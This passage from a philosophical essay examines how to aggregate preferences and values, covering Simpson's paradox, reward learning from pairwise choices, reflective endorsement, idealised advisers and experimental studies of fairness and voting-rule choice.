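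Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were more likely to get in overall even though, by their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate. More women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into. Suppose an easy department admits 60 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, and a hard one admits 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. If 90 of 100 men apply to the easy department and 90 of 100 women apply to the hard one, and the rest apply to the other department, 55 men and 25 women get in.

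The arithmetic is similar, but the comparison doesn't clearly support the robot's choice. Someone who wanted to know whether the departments treated women worse should look at the results within each department, where women did better. The equivalent for the robot is to look at how each theory compares the two rooms, and both theories rank the left room higher.

The verdict for the right room also disappears if we keep the scores and use the same weights for both rooms. Whatever those weights are, the left room wins by exactly 1, because it scores 1 higher on each theory. Oddly, the adjusted method can change its recommendation when we add the same amount to both of a theory's scores. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room is still 1 better on that theory, and an ordinary weighted average would recommend the same room as before. But with Szabo and Modgil's weights,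 the left room now scores 4 and the right room 3, so the robot switches to the left room.

None of this shows that the robot should save the insulin. In Szabo and Modgil's story, a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. The insulin would then matter less, and both theories might rank the right room higher. So the scores needed correcting, and an ordinary average of the corrected scores could send the robot to the patient without going against both theories' rankings. If the robot couldn't forecast better, it could lower its estimate of the insulin's value to allow for the chance that the blockade would end.

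### Accurate inputs that leave something out

When the three friends voted on restaurants, Zoe's ballot was accurate but didn't show that one restaurant could put her in hospital. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) discusses Pearce's argument that people's preferences between two options aren't enough for society to choose between them. It adds information by considering how people rank options that nobody can choose. In one example, each of four children has an extra option in which that child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. A child who ranks this option last shows that she cares more about staying alive than about toys.

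The friends could do something similar by adding "no dinner" to the ballot. If Zoe ranks it above the sushi bar while Tess and Will rank it last, the rankings show a difference that was missing from the original vote. But a method that uses this information violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does.

The same problem arises when developers train AI models on people's choices between pairs of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a standard way of fitting such choices ranks responses as the Borda count would. It also cites a finding that pooling people's choices while ignoring hidden differences in their circumstances can give results very different from expected utility. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 unit of utility from response A instead of B, while the other 40 per cent lose 5 units. A wins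 most comparisons, but the average change in utility is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies a case that comes close to the two-way test. It treats principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language" as voters. Earlier work had shown that a simple scoring model trained on the voters' comparisons can violate the Pareto principle by preferring a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. Hollender and Kraiczy changed the method to allow more complicated scoring models, and found that the violation was still possible for models of any fixed size they considered. With uniform data, the Pareto principle held. This suggests that the selection of comparisons caused the failure, even if every comparison was accurate.

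Missing information can be a fault in the method rather than the inputs, because the method determines what people get to report. Zoe had nowhere on her ballot to mention the peanut oil. If the ballot had asked about allergies and she had left the space blank, the fault would have been in the inputs.

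## How much endorsement on reflection proves

Suppose Zoe and her friends add a question about allergies to their ballot, learn exactly how the scoring works, look at which restaurants it would have picked over the past year, and still like the method. This is reflective endorsement, which means approval that lasts after people learn the facts, hear the arguments and see what their approval commits them to. It is hard to say what more anyone could ask of their method, and some philosophers think there is nothing more to ask.

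### The last place to stand

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to the wants people have about their own wants. For example, a smoker named Nora might crave a cigarette and also wish the craving wouldn't move her to smoke. Frankfurt thought she sides against the craving by having this wish, so if she smokes anyway, she can truthfully say the craving moved her against her will.

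Gary Watson objected that a want about a want is only another want, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the first. Nora might resent her wish to quit, which she picked up from a nagging sister, and then feel guilty about the resentment. Frankfurt later compared this kind of reflection to checking a sum. Someone adding up a column of figures could go on checking forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident she would get the same answer again. Similarly, Nora can stop when she no longer feels torn about quitting and doesn't expect to.

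Christine Korsgaard made a more general argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A person can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Having the impulse doesn't settle the question, so she has to work out whether she can endorse acting on it. If somebody tells her she endorsed the wrong thing, she can assess the criticism only by reflecting more.

This is a good argument that people can't avoid relying on reflection, but a weaker one that reflection can't go wrong. An accountant can check her arithmetic only by doing more arithmetic, and careful accountants still sometimes make the same mistake twice. G. A. Cohen raised the case of a gangster who thinks hard about his code of loyalty and violence and endorses all of it. Korsgaard replied that if the gangster had reflected far enough, he would have come to value the humanity in everyone. So her defence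 also depends on a claim about where reflection leads.

### Methods that recommend themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis studied methods for predicting what we haven't observed from what we have. Rudolf Carnap had described a family of these methods that differ in a single number, λ. If a bag holds only red and blue balls, and *r* of the *n* balls drawn so far were red, the chance that the next ball is red is

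(r + λ/2) / (n + λ)

according to the method with that value of λ. The larger λ is, the more slowly the method learns from the sample. After five red balls in a row, the method with λ = 2 gives a chance of 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The method with λ = 0, known as the straight rule, gives 5/5, so anyone who follows it is certain that the next ball will be red.

We can also use a method like this to estimate how accurate it and its rivals are. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thinks it would be unreasonable to adopt a method that isn't immodest, since following it would give you grounds for preferring a different one.

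A simple version of the test shows how little it takes to pass. Red counts as 1 and blue as 0, and a forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The table gives each method's expected error on the sixth ball.

| Whose estimate | Error of the straight rule | Error of the λ = 2 method |
|---|---|---|
| The straight rule's | 0 | 0.02 |
| The λ = 2 method's | 0.14 | 0.12 |

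Each method comes out ahead by its own estimate, but that doesn't make it reasonable to follow. Someone who bet her house on red after five draws would be foolish, however well the straight rule did by its own estimate.

Lewis's own version of the test was more selective. He found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest, which seemed to settle which one to use. But that method is sometimes the straight rule, which Lewis thought nobody could reasonably adopt, so he suggested reconsidering the assumptions. Stephen Spielman proposed that estimates of accuracy should ignore possibilities the evidence has excluded. With that change, all of Carnap's methods are immodest whatever the evidence, so immodesty no longer helps in choosing between them.

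In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) makes a related argument about disagreement. Suppose Dina and Raj are equally good at arithmetic, add up the same bill and get different totals. Under a conciliatory policy, each should become less confident in their own total. Suppose also that Dina accepts this policy, but Raj, who has thought about it as carefully as she has, believes that people should stick to their own reasoning. If Dina applies the policy to this dispute, she has to move towards Raj's view, and so, it seems, towards conciliating less.

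Elga compares the policy to a consumer magazine that tells readers to buy only toaster X and also to trust a rival magazine, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of that advice. He concludes that a coherent policy has to make an exception for disagreement about disagreement. The exception may look like special pleading, and Elga imagines a reader complaining that the magazine has rated itself the best of its kind for 28 years running. He answers that a magazine can't recommend a toaster and also tell readers to ignore its recommendations.

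Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, replies that the policy requires Dina only to stop believing in it. She can do that and go on conciliating, much as lovers who kiss can add to the general happiness without thinking about it. Doubting a policy while following it is possible, unlike buying only X and only Y. Elga had anticipated this reply, and argued that what Dina does should change with her opinion of the policy. Littlejohn points out that this needs a further principle connecting people's methods with their beliefs about methods. On one reading, the principle forbids only a mismatch between the two and leaves open which should change.

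Recommending a rival is a problem for a method if the people who use it act on the recommendation, and perhaps only then. When a method recommends itself, that shows very little. The dictatorships in Koray's theorem recommend themselves, and a pill that made someone care only about paperclips would also make her glad she had taken it.

A defender of reflective endorsement can reasonably reply that she judges a method by a person's wider values, not just by the method's own standard. Zoe can judge a voting rule by whether it is fair, quick and suitable for people with allergies, and most rules can't pass all of those tests just by meeting their own standard. This answers the objection as long as Zoe's values don't come from the method she is judging, as they did in the pill case.

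### Contentment that comes too easily

Armstrong's complaint that very simple preferences, or none, easily reach equilibrium applies here too. Someone who thinks every outcome is equally good will never find a conflict among her values and will have no objection to any method of combining them. If stability on reflection were the measure of success, she would have done better than Maya, who has worried about population ethics for years.

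Catherine Elgin's rule against giving up commitments without a reason would stop people from abandoning their values just to be consistent. But people can also reach an empty or alien set of values by steps that each seem reasonable. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that self-consistency is a "local condition", meaning that it depends on whether a set of values is acceptable by its own standards, not on how much the values have changed. He imagined a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved self wants to be more compassionate still, until one of them values insects as much as people. The next values rocks as much as people, and then gets rid of people because they damage mountains.

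Suppose each self gives people 10 per cent less weight than the one before. After 20 steps they have

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

of their original weight. Every self approved of its successor, but the first would have been appalled by the last.

Armstrong's remedy is to keep checking the later selves against the starting point, so that what counts as compassion depends partly on what it meant to the person who first wanted more of it. If the original self also has to approve each step, and won't let people fall below half their original weight, the process stops after six steps, with people's weight at 0.53. The same check would also stop some improvements, just as Yudkowsky's judge from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000. Armstrong doesn't give the starting point a veto, because some of a person's preferences rest on false beliefs, and he says he hasn't captured everything people mean by moral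 improvement.

His remedy also changes what endorsement is supposed to prove. Whether the final self is content still matters, but so does the view of the person who started the process, even though she has done the least reflecting.

### Different routes, different ends

Tom gives away 20 per cent of his income and wonders whether that is right. There is one argument that he should give 50 per cent and another that he should give nothing. Like many people, he dismisses conclusions that are too far from what he already thinks. Suppose he moves halfway towards any conclusion within 30 percentage points of his current view and ignores the rest.

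| Which argument he hears first | After hearing both | After many rounds of both |
|---|---|---|
| For giving 50 per cent | 35 | Close to 50 |
| For giving nothing | 10 | Close to 0 |

He hears the same arguments equally often either way. At the end he has no doubts, and he finds the other argument as unconvincing as his other self finds the one he accepts.

If Tom always moves halfway to the conclusion of each argument he hears, he never settles, and swings between about 33 and 17 per cent depending on which argument he heard last. If he keeps a running average of the arguments' conclusions instead, he ends up at about 25. Neither procedure dismisses distant conclusions, so someone who says that an ideal reasoner wouldn't dismiss them still has to decide which procedure is ideal.

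Full information seems the least arbitrary requirement, because it doesn't favour anybody's values. It deals well with simple mistakes, like asking for the wrong box when you want the diamond. But Tom's problem isn't a lack of facts. Critics of idealisation add that if he can't work out from the facts he has now how much to care about strangers, having the rest may not help.

Tom could choose the procedure himself. He might trust his judgement more when he is calm, or after he has met the people his money would help. But he may be as torn about the procedure as he was about the money. This approach also gives his present views about reflection an authority that none of his other views have. If he learned that his favourite procedure would make him stop loving his children, he would surely be entitled to doubt the procedure. He could ask instead which procedure he would choose after ideal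 reflection, but that is circular, like asking a wiser self what wisdom is.

Some experiences make the choice especially hard. Suppose almost everyone who spends a year in a certain monastery comes to value silence above friendship, though nobody there lies to them. Hana, whose friends matter most to her, knows that this would happen to her too. Before going, she would say the year would change her values, and afterwards she would say it had shown her what mattered. If her ideal self has had every experience, it has been to the monastery, but also to places that would have had the opposite effect.

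It is also unclear why Hana should listen to a self who knew everything. Such a self would need a mind far larger than a human one, and might want things she couldn't understand. We take advice from doctors whose reasoning we can't follow, but we can see whether their patients recover. On the theory that idealised attitudes make things valuable, Hana has no similar way to check her idealised self's advice, because no outcome is good independently of that self's attitudes.

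The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory helps a little, because it keeps the idealised self's advice relevant to the actual person. Adler (2016) explains in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that Railton's idealised self says what it would want the actual person to want in her actual situation, rather than what it wants for itself. A woman who knew every street in Lisbon would have no use for a map, but she would want her ignorant self to carry one. Hana could still understand the advice, however, and ask why it should bind her.

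One view is that what Hana would want on reflection doesn't settle what she should value unless she lets it. Her imagined selves are advisers, and what she would want under various conditions is just another fact for her to take into account. If her ideal self turned out to be a monster, she could refuse to become it, which seems to me the most natural thing to say about that case. But then when Hana endorses something, she is partly deciding what to value and not only finding it out, so her endorsement can't show that she would have been mistaken to decide differently.

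The best defence of reflection is that its end points may agree on a lot. Tom won't think he should give away 80 per cent wherever he ends up, so he can be fairly confident about that without knowing which procedure is ideal. "What he would think on reflection" might be vague at the edges and still be useful, as many terms are. Some people argue that we should always bet on the end points agreeing, because we gain by following them if they agree and lose nothing if they don't, since no answer was then better than the rest. But Hana loses something if she gives up her friends because one arbitrary procedure among many told her to. The bet is better for someone who doesn't yet know what she cares about.

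Agreement can also come from a flaw in the process. Armstrong argues that if people with very different values all reach similar conclusions, the process may be discarding most of their original values.

### When ideal advisers disagree

All these difficulties arise for a single person. Some philosophers identify moral facts with what a whole community would prefer if its members were rational, well informed and impartial. Adler asks what the moral facts would be if these idealised people, or advisers, still disagreed.

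Adler adapts Arrow's framework to find out. Each adviser ranks the options, and a rule turns their rankings into a ranking of how morally good the options are. Both the advisers and the rule may leave two options unranked, which Arrow didn't allow. The rule must treat all advisers equally. If they all prefer one option to another, the rule must rank it higher, and if they all think it at least as good, the rule must rank it at least as good. The rule's comparison of two options must depend only on how the advisers rank those two. If there are more than two options and the advisers could have any combination of rankings, he proves that the only possible rule ranks one option at least as good as another if and only if every adviser does.

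To see why, suppose we relax the rule so that one option is better than another whenever any 999 of 1,000 advisers agree that it is.

| Advisers | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 998 | a, b, c |
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 1 | b, c, a |

Suppose one option is better than another whenever all but one of 1,000 advisers prefer it. All but one prefer *a* to *b*, and all but one prefer *b* to *c*. Then *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, so *a* is better than *c*. But only 998 advisers prefer *a* to *c*, so 998 must be enough to make an option better. We can repeat the argument with smaller groups until fewer than half the advisers are enough. Two opposed groups could then each make their own favourite better than the other's, which is impossible.

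If 999 of 1,000 ideal advisers prefer a library to a park and one prefers the park, neither is better under this rule. They aren't equally good either. If they were, adding a bench to the park would make it the better option, but the 999 may still prefer the library. A town therefore couldn't use the rule to decide which to build.

One reply Adler considers is Michael Smith's view that fully rational people would agree, because being rational partly means having desires that one can justify to anybody. In Adler's example, Sarah impartially prefers much higher taxes and more equality because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. That reason needn't move someone with different parents, yet Sarah doesn't seem irrational. Adler thinks one can reasonably accept or reject Smith's account of rationality.

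The advisers might disagree less widely. None of them will think it better to torture more babies, for example. Majority voting works if there are only two options, or if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of advisers is odd. But suppose we require that the same pattern of rankings give the same result whatever the subject, and suppose that on some subjects any pattern is possible. Then the unanimity rule applies to every subject with more than two options, including those where majority voting would have worked.

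We could also let the comparison between two options depend on what other options are available, as the Borda count does, or on how strongly advisers feel. Adler is doubtful about both. It would be odd for the ranking of a policy promoting happiness against one promoting liberty to depend on whether the government was also considering a third policy about health. And we don't normally say that Phyllis would be morally more satisfied by a ban on factory farming than Francine would be by its continuation. But Adler allows that the unanimity rule may leave so much undecided that we should give up one of the principles behind it.

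So idealising people doesn't remove the need for a method of combining what they want. We could ask the advisers which method to use, but they might disagree about that too. Suppose one prefers majority voting, another the Borda count, and a third the unanimity rule. If we combine their rankings of methods by the unanimity rule, no method comes out better than the others. If we use majority voting, we have already sided with the first adviser. Agreement on a method would settle the matter for people who think endorsement is what counts, but only if the advisers reached it themselves.

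### Before, after and from inside

People can also change their minds about a method they endorsed. Suppose a town has 100 places at its best school and 250 children who want them. Before the draw, nearly all the parents agree to a lottery. Afterwards, most parents of the 150 children who missed out call it a stupid way to choose a school. Five years later, the children have friends and favourite teachers at their schools, and almost everyone approves of the lottery again.

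The first endorsement could not have come from self-interest, because nobody knew who would win. But the parents might not have thought about what the lottery would do. If it sent twins to schools at opposite ends of the town and the parents then objected, they would be responding to something they had learned about the method, so their objection should count for more than their earlier approval. If a father objects only because his son lost, his earlier approval is the better guide.

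People who live with a method know things about it that nobody could learn from a description. But they have also had time to get used to it, and it may have shaped what they want. Armstrong described an extreme case to the Future of Life Institute, in which somebody breeds a race of people who strongly want to be slaves, although they don't particularly enjoy it. These people would sincerely endorse their society, but they would presumably have endorsed whatever role their breeders had chosen for them.

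Approval is good evidence only if people would be less likely to give it to a bad method. Suppose people who have lived under a good method approve of it 90 per cent of the time, while people who have lived under a bad one get used to it and approve 80 per cent of the time. Someone who began by thinking a method equally likely to be good or bad should, on hearing that its people approve, raise her confidence in it to only

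0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

If they disapprove, her confidence should fall further, to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 33 per cent. Their disapproval can therefore be stronger evidence than their approval.

This calculation assumes that a method can be good or bad regardless of what people think of it. A philosopher who believes that endorsement is what makes a method good can't use it to choose between the parents' three opinions. She might count the most informed opinion, which favours the last one, but then it is hard to exclude the breeders' slaves. She might instead require all three to agree, as Armstrong's check on compassion suggests. That would exclude the slaves if nobody would have approved of the breeding beforehand. But it would also mean that one bad afternoon at the school gates could outweigh five good years.

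When the opinions conflict, it seems best to ask why people changed their minds. A new fact about the method, like the separated twins, favours the later opinion, while a personal loss favours the earlier one. If the method itself changed people's values, it is harder to say which opinion should count. John Stuart Mill thought that to compare two pleasures we should ask people who have experienced both. Similarly, parents who have lived under both a lottery and an entrance exam are probably better judges than those who know only one. But if Hana spent a year in the monastery and then a year back among her friends, her verdict might depend on which came last.

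## What people endorse when they are shown methods and their results

Hana, Tom and the parents in the school lottery are invented, and so is what they approve of. Several researchers have asked real people which divisions, principles and voting rules they approve of. One team also had people choose a principle and then live under it.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. Most applicants were between 18 and 23. Each applicant saw only one version of the question, at the end of the entrance examination, and had five minutes to answer it.

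In the first version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. They want the fruit only for the vitamin, and they can't trade afterwards. In the second version, the men differ in taste. Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the third, both men want the vitamin but disagree about how much of it each fruit contains. Jones believes there are 100 milligrams in a grapefruit and none in an avocado, Smith believes there are 50 in each, and nobody knows the truth.

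In all three versions, *x* grapefruit and *y* avocados are worth 100*x* to Jones and 50*x* + 50*y* to Smith. Smith gets whatever Jones doesn't, and the table shows the percentage of people who chose each division.

| Jones gets | Worth to Jones | Worth to Smith | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8 | 9 | 34 |
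| 6 grapefruit | 600 | 900 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 800 | 800 | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 900 | 750 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 1,200 | 600 | 2 | 35 | 7 |

The last division has the largest total, so someone who adds up the numbers would choose it. Only 2 per cent chose it when the numbers described needs, but 35 per cent did when the numbers described tastes. Support for the division that makes the worse-off man as well off as possible, 800 each, was 82 per cent for needs and 28 per cent for tastes.

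A method given only the fruit and these numbers must treat needs and tastes alike. If the two groups were similar, at least 54 per cent of people (82 − 28) would choose 800 each when the numbers measure needs, but a different division when they measure tastes. No such method could match both choices, so these people must care about something the numbers leave out.

Under the two-way test, the obvious way to correct the inputs is to label each number as a need or a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that this would work outside invented problems. A sculptor's requirement for very expensive materials might be a need, a taste or something else. A difference in beliefs can also look just like a difference in taste. If each man would pay a cent for each milligram he believes he would get, Jones would pay a dollar for a grapefruit and Smith 50 cents.

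Yaari and Bar-Hillel then changed the example so that Smith absorbs less of the vitamin. If he gets 20 milligrams from each fruit, the men can get equal amounts only if Jones's share drops from eight grapefruit to four, and 82 per cent of another 146 people chose that division. If Smith gets 9.1 milligrams, Jones's share has to drop to two grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 people chose equal amounts. Most people therefore accepted the rule in the first two cases and rejected it in the third, and someone seeking reflective equilibrium would want to know this before adopting the rule.

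When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound instead of 50, the share of people who gave both men equal value fell from 28 to 6 per cent, while the share who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 per cent. People seem willing to compensate a man for a poor metabolism but not for liking fruit only mildly.

The wording may have influenced some of these answers. Where a problem involved vitamins, the answer sheet showed how much each man would get, which made 800 each easy to notice. The tastes problem had no vitamins, which could explain part of the drop from 82 to 28 per cent. This is less likely to explain the later fall to 6 per cent, since both of those versions were about taste.

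Labelling the numbers as needs isn't enough either. In another version, Smith needs a vitamin found only in avocados. Jones needs one found only in grapefruit, but he also has to eat half as many avocados as grapefruit to absorb it. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the first version, but only 37 per cent of 110 people chose 800 each, while 38 per cent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. (The option of 900 and 750 was missing by mistake, though few had chosen it before.) The 1,200 and 600 division gives Jones all the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and splits the avocados equally. People may have thought it fair for that reason, which can't be seen from the totals.

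The fruit in these studies was hypothetical. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), who also used a questionnaire to study fairness, mention the common criticism that such questions give people too little incentive. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit they have no evidence that people would divide real fruit the same way, but they argue that hypothetical answers are more relevant to what people think is just. This is plausible, since people don't always do what they think is fair.

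Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the beliefs problem to 44 economists and graduate students in economics. Even with several weeks to consider it, more than half chose the most puzzling answer, which gives Jones eight grapefruit. This division looks equal only because each man's share is measured by his own beliefs, so each thinks he is getting 800 milligrams. If Jones is right about the fruit, he gets 800 and Smith gets 400, and if Smith is right, the amounts are reversed.

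### Choosing a principle and then living under it

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments in which groups of students chose a principle for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran the earliest of these with Cheryl Eavey. In most groups, the experimenters later assigned each member an income at random. In others, members earned money at a task they hadn't seen when they chose the principle.

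The groups considered four principles: maximising the average income, maximising the lowest income (Rawls's difference principle), maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Of 81 groups in Florida, Manitoba, Maryland and Poland, 78 per cent chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. Many students worried that people would go hungry without a minimum, but they also wanted to leave people a reason to work. Rawls's own principle also did badly in two other experiments cited by Teng, Yang and Wang, in which only 13.7 and 9 per cent of participants followed it.

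The students agreed more about the principle than about how much it should guarantee. The average minimum was about $10,000 to $11,000 a year in the three North American locations and nearly $20,000 in Poland. A Polish group and a Canadian group could therefore endorse the same method and reject each other's results.

People can still be partial when they choose a principle without knowing their income. One student said he expected to be making a great deal of money by the time he was over 50, and argued accordingly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether differences in outlook mattered by comparing Polish and North American students. The two groups differed in their economic aspirations and attitudes to risk, but they mostly chose the same principle. Because all the participants were students, the comparison doesn't show what people of other ages and occupations would have chosen.

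Some groups then worked under the principle, correcting spelling mistakes for pay. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed those who had earned more than the minimum to bring the others up to it. Everyone could see how much money they lost or gained under the principle. In other groups, the experimenters imposed a guaranteed minimum without discussion.

Support for the principle barely changed once people knew how it affected them. Of 105 people, 68 ranked it first before they started work and 66 did so at the end. Average satisfaction went from 3.80 to 3.85. Among the 101 people whose answers were complete enough to compare, 21 finished more satisfied and 18 less. Final satisfaction averaged 4.00 among those who had paid tax and 3.71 among those who had received money, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

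This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because people endorsed the principle again after some of them had lost money under it. But the experiment lasted only three rounds, and someone can be content to lose part of an experimental payment and still resent losing part of her salary every month for 30 years.

People were also more satisfied if they had chosen the principle themselves.

| | Chose the principle | Had it imposed on them |
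|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the first round | 3.94 | 3.33 |
| Satisfaction after the last round | 3.90 | 3.60 |
| Mistakes corrected in the first round | 5.82 | 5.70 |
| Mistakes corrected in the last round | 7.02 | 6.02 |

Both groups lived under the same kind of rule, so some of the first group's approval seems to have come from having had a say. Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the imposed principle became more popular as people got used to it. That is possible, but the first figure for this group comes from only 15 people and the last from 42, so the rise could also be due to differences in who answered.

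The groups that had chosen the principle also improved more at the task. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1990), in *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production*, reported that this was especially true of the people who received money. Frohlich and Oppenheimer recognise that the discussion might have created team spirit, but they doubt this is the whole explanation. Later work also suggests that choosing a rule can itself affect behaviour. Kamei (2023), in *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace*, found that some teams of three voluntarily reduced their members' private benefits for the good of the team, and that making this choice raised their productivity.

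A group that says it is happy with a method may be happy with how it adopted the method rather than with what the method does. The people who had no choice provide better evidence about what the method does. They too ranked the guaranteed minimum above the other principles, both before and after working under it, which suggests that its popularity didn't depend on the pleasure of choosing.

More recent work also suggests that people dislike extremes of both equality and inequality. Siebert and Childs (2024), in *Preferences for and Productivity Consequences of Different Fairness Paradigms of Income Distribution*, had three players earn money through effort and then decide how to share it. Equal shares led to the lowest output and a tournament-style division to the highest, but players often rejected both. So a method can be more productive than the alternatives and still be unpopular with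 the people it applies to.

### Voting theorists choose a voting rule

At a 2010 workshop in Normandy, 22 specialists voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. They nominated 18 rules and chose among them by approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of options and the one with the most approvals wins (Laslier 2011, *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*).

| Rule | Approvals out of 22 |
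|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Alternative vote (eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers those votes) | 10 |
| Copeland's rule (elects whoever wins the most head-to-head contests) | 9 |
| Two-round majority | 6 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Plurality | 0 |

Using approval voting, the voters therefore chose approval voting over 17 rivals. But William Gehrlein, one of the voters, pointed out that it was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". This qualification matters because an approval ballot doesn't distinguish a voter's favourite from an option she merely finds acceptable. Hannu Nurmi ranked approval voting fourth, and Laslier slightly preferred range voting, in which voters grade every candidate. Both still approved of approval voting, and their votes counted as much as those of people who liked it best.

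The choice of voting rule probably exaggerated the winner's support more than it changed who won. Eight people approved of approval voting but not of the alternative vote, three did the opposite, and the other 11 approved of both or neither. If people prefer what they approve of to what they don't, the alternative vote would have won a head-to-head contest only if at least nine of those 11 preferred it. That split is possible, but very lopsided.

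Plurality's score of zero doesn't mean that everyone ranked it last, and two other rules also received no approvals. Dan Felsenthal ranked it fourteenth out of 18, two places above approval voting. Nicholas Miller thought plurality worked perfectly well in most American general elections, because they effectively have only two candidates. William Zwicker, who had suggested using approval voting, approved of many rules because he was undecided, and noted that this was also the best strategy for making plurality look bad. Even so, none of these 22 specialists approved of plurality for electing a mayor, although it is widely used.

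The specialists judged the rules differently from the voters in Koray's theorem, who care only about which candidate each rule elects. No candidates were standing for mayor, so the specialists talked about whether ordinary people would understand the count and whether voters could gain by voting dishonestly. Antoinette Baujard, for example, approved only of approval voting. She would have preferred range voting in an ideal world, but worried that some voters would be better than others at manipulating it.

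The vote was also improvised. Participants wrote the candidate rules on a board without much time to consider them, and Laslier realised afterwards that some had imagined a whole town electing the mayor and others a small council. Nicolaus Tideman thought the exercise was a reasonable way to gauge the general level of support for each rule, but he wouldn't have used it to decide which was best. Laslier suggested repeating the experiment now that people know the result. A second vote would be more strategic, since supporters of the losing rules would have a reason to approve of fewer rivals.

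### Letting people choose how to combine their values

Researchers have also collected people's values to guide machines. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and his colleagues published in 2018. It gathered about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare if it couldn't avoid killing someone. Participants strongly favoured sparing children and slightly favoured executives over homeless people. The researchers said that policymakers needn't follow these preferences, but should expect to explain themselves if they gave children no special protection. They had asked participants to judge particular accidents, but not whether a car should obey the combined result.

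People's choices may also misrepresent what they value. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people sometimes choose under pressure or adapt to having few options. She cites experiments in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. She also cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems and arrived at different rules from the developers'. Asking more people won't necessarily correct this, because some communities can organise such discussions more easily than others.

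The Moral Machine also left its researchers to decide how to combine the answers. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, propose letting people's own ethical principles settle this. Each person says how strongly she prefers a utilitarian principle to an egalitarian one, or the reverse, and the answers determine a number *p*. If the people's values are x₁, x₂ and so on, the method then returns the value *s* that minimises

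(|x₁ − s|ᵖ + |x₂ − s|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − s|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The method finds a compromise as close as possible to everybody's values, and a larger *p* gives more influence to the people furthest from that compromise. Suppose five residents say what fraction of a town's spare budget should go to its library rather than its roads, and their answers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| Value of *p* | Share for the library | How the method treats the answers |
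|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Takes the middle answer |
| 2 | 0.34 | Takes the ordinary average |
| Infinite | 0.50 | Splits the difference between the two extremes |

Trevorrow and Ajmeri count the first row as utilitarian and the last as egalitarian. Someone could endorse the utilitarian principle and still reject the formula in the first row. If each resident's dissatisfaction grows with the square of her distance from the result, the ordinary average minimises total dissatisfaction.

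People who disagree about principles also need some way to settle on one value of *p*. Trevorrow and Ajmeri combine the residents' views about principles in many ways, each with a different *p*, and average the results. This gives the residents more control than applying a designer's favourite principle would, but the designers still chose to average the results.

In tests, the method represented people's values better than rival methods did when people's principles matched their personal values. It also did better when the score took people's principles into account, which is unsurprising because the rival methods didn't use that information. The personal values came from the European Social Survey, but Trevorrow and Ajmeri simulated the preferences about principles. The tests therefore measure how close the results were to people's stated and simulated views, but they can't establish whether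 anyone would approve of the results.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, prefer to match the method to the decision. They recommend a low *p* when most residents have taken part and broadly agree, and a very high *p* for changes like converting stairs to ramps, which are vital to a few people and make little difference to the rest. They also warn that agreement about values doesn't guarantee agreement about decisions. They suggest looking for combined values that lead to decisions as close as possible to those each person's own values would lead to.

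That test could reject a good compromise. Suppose Rosa cares only about road safety and Ned cares only about greenery, and the town can afford one project.

| Project | Score for safety | Score for greenery | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Trees | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Cycle path | 6 | 6 | 6 |

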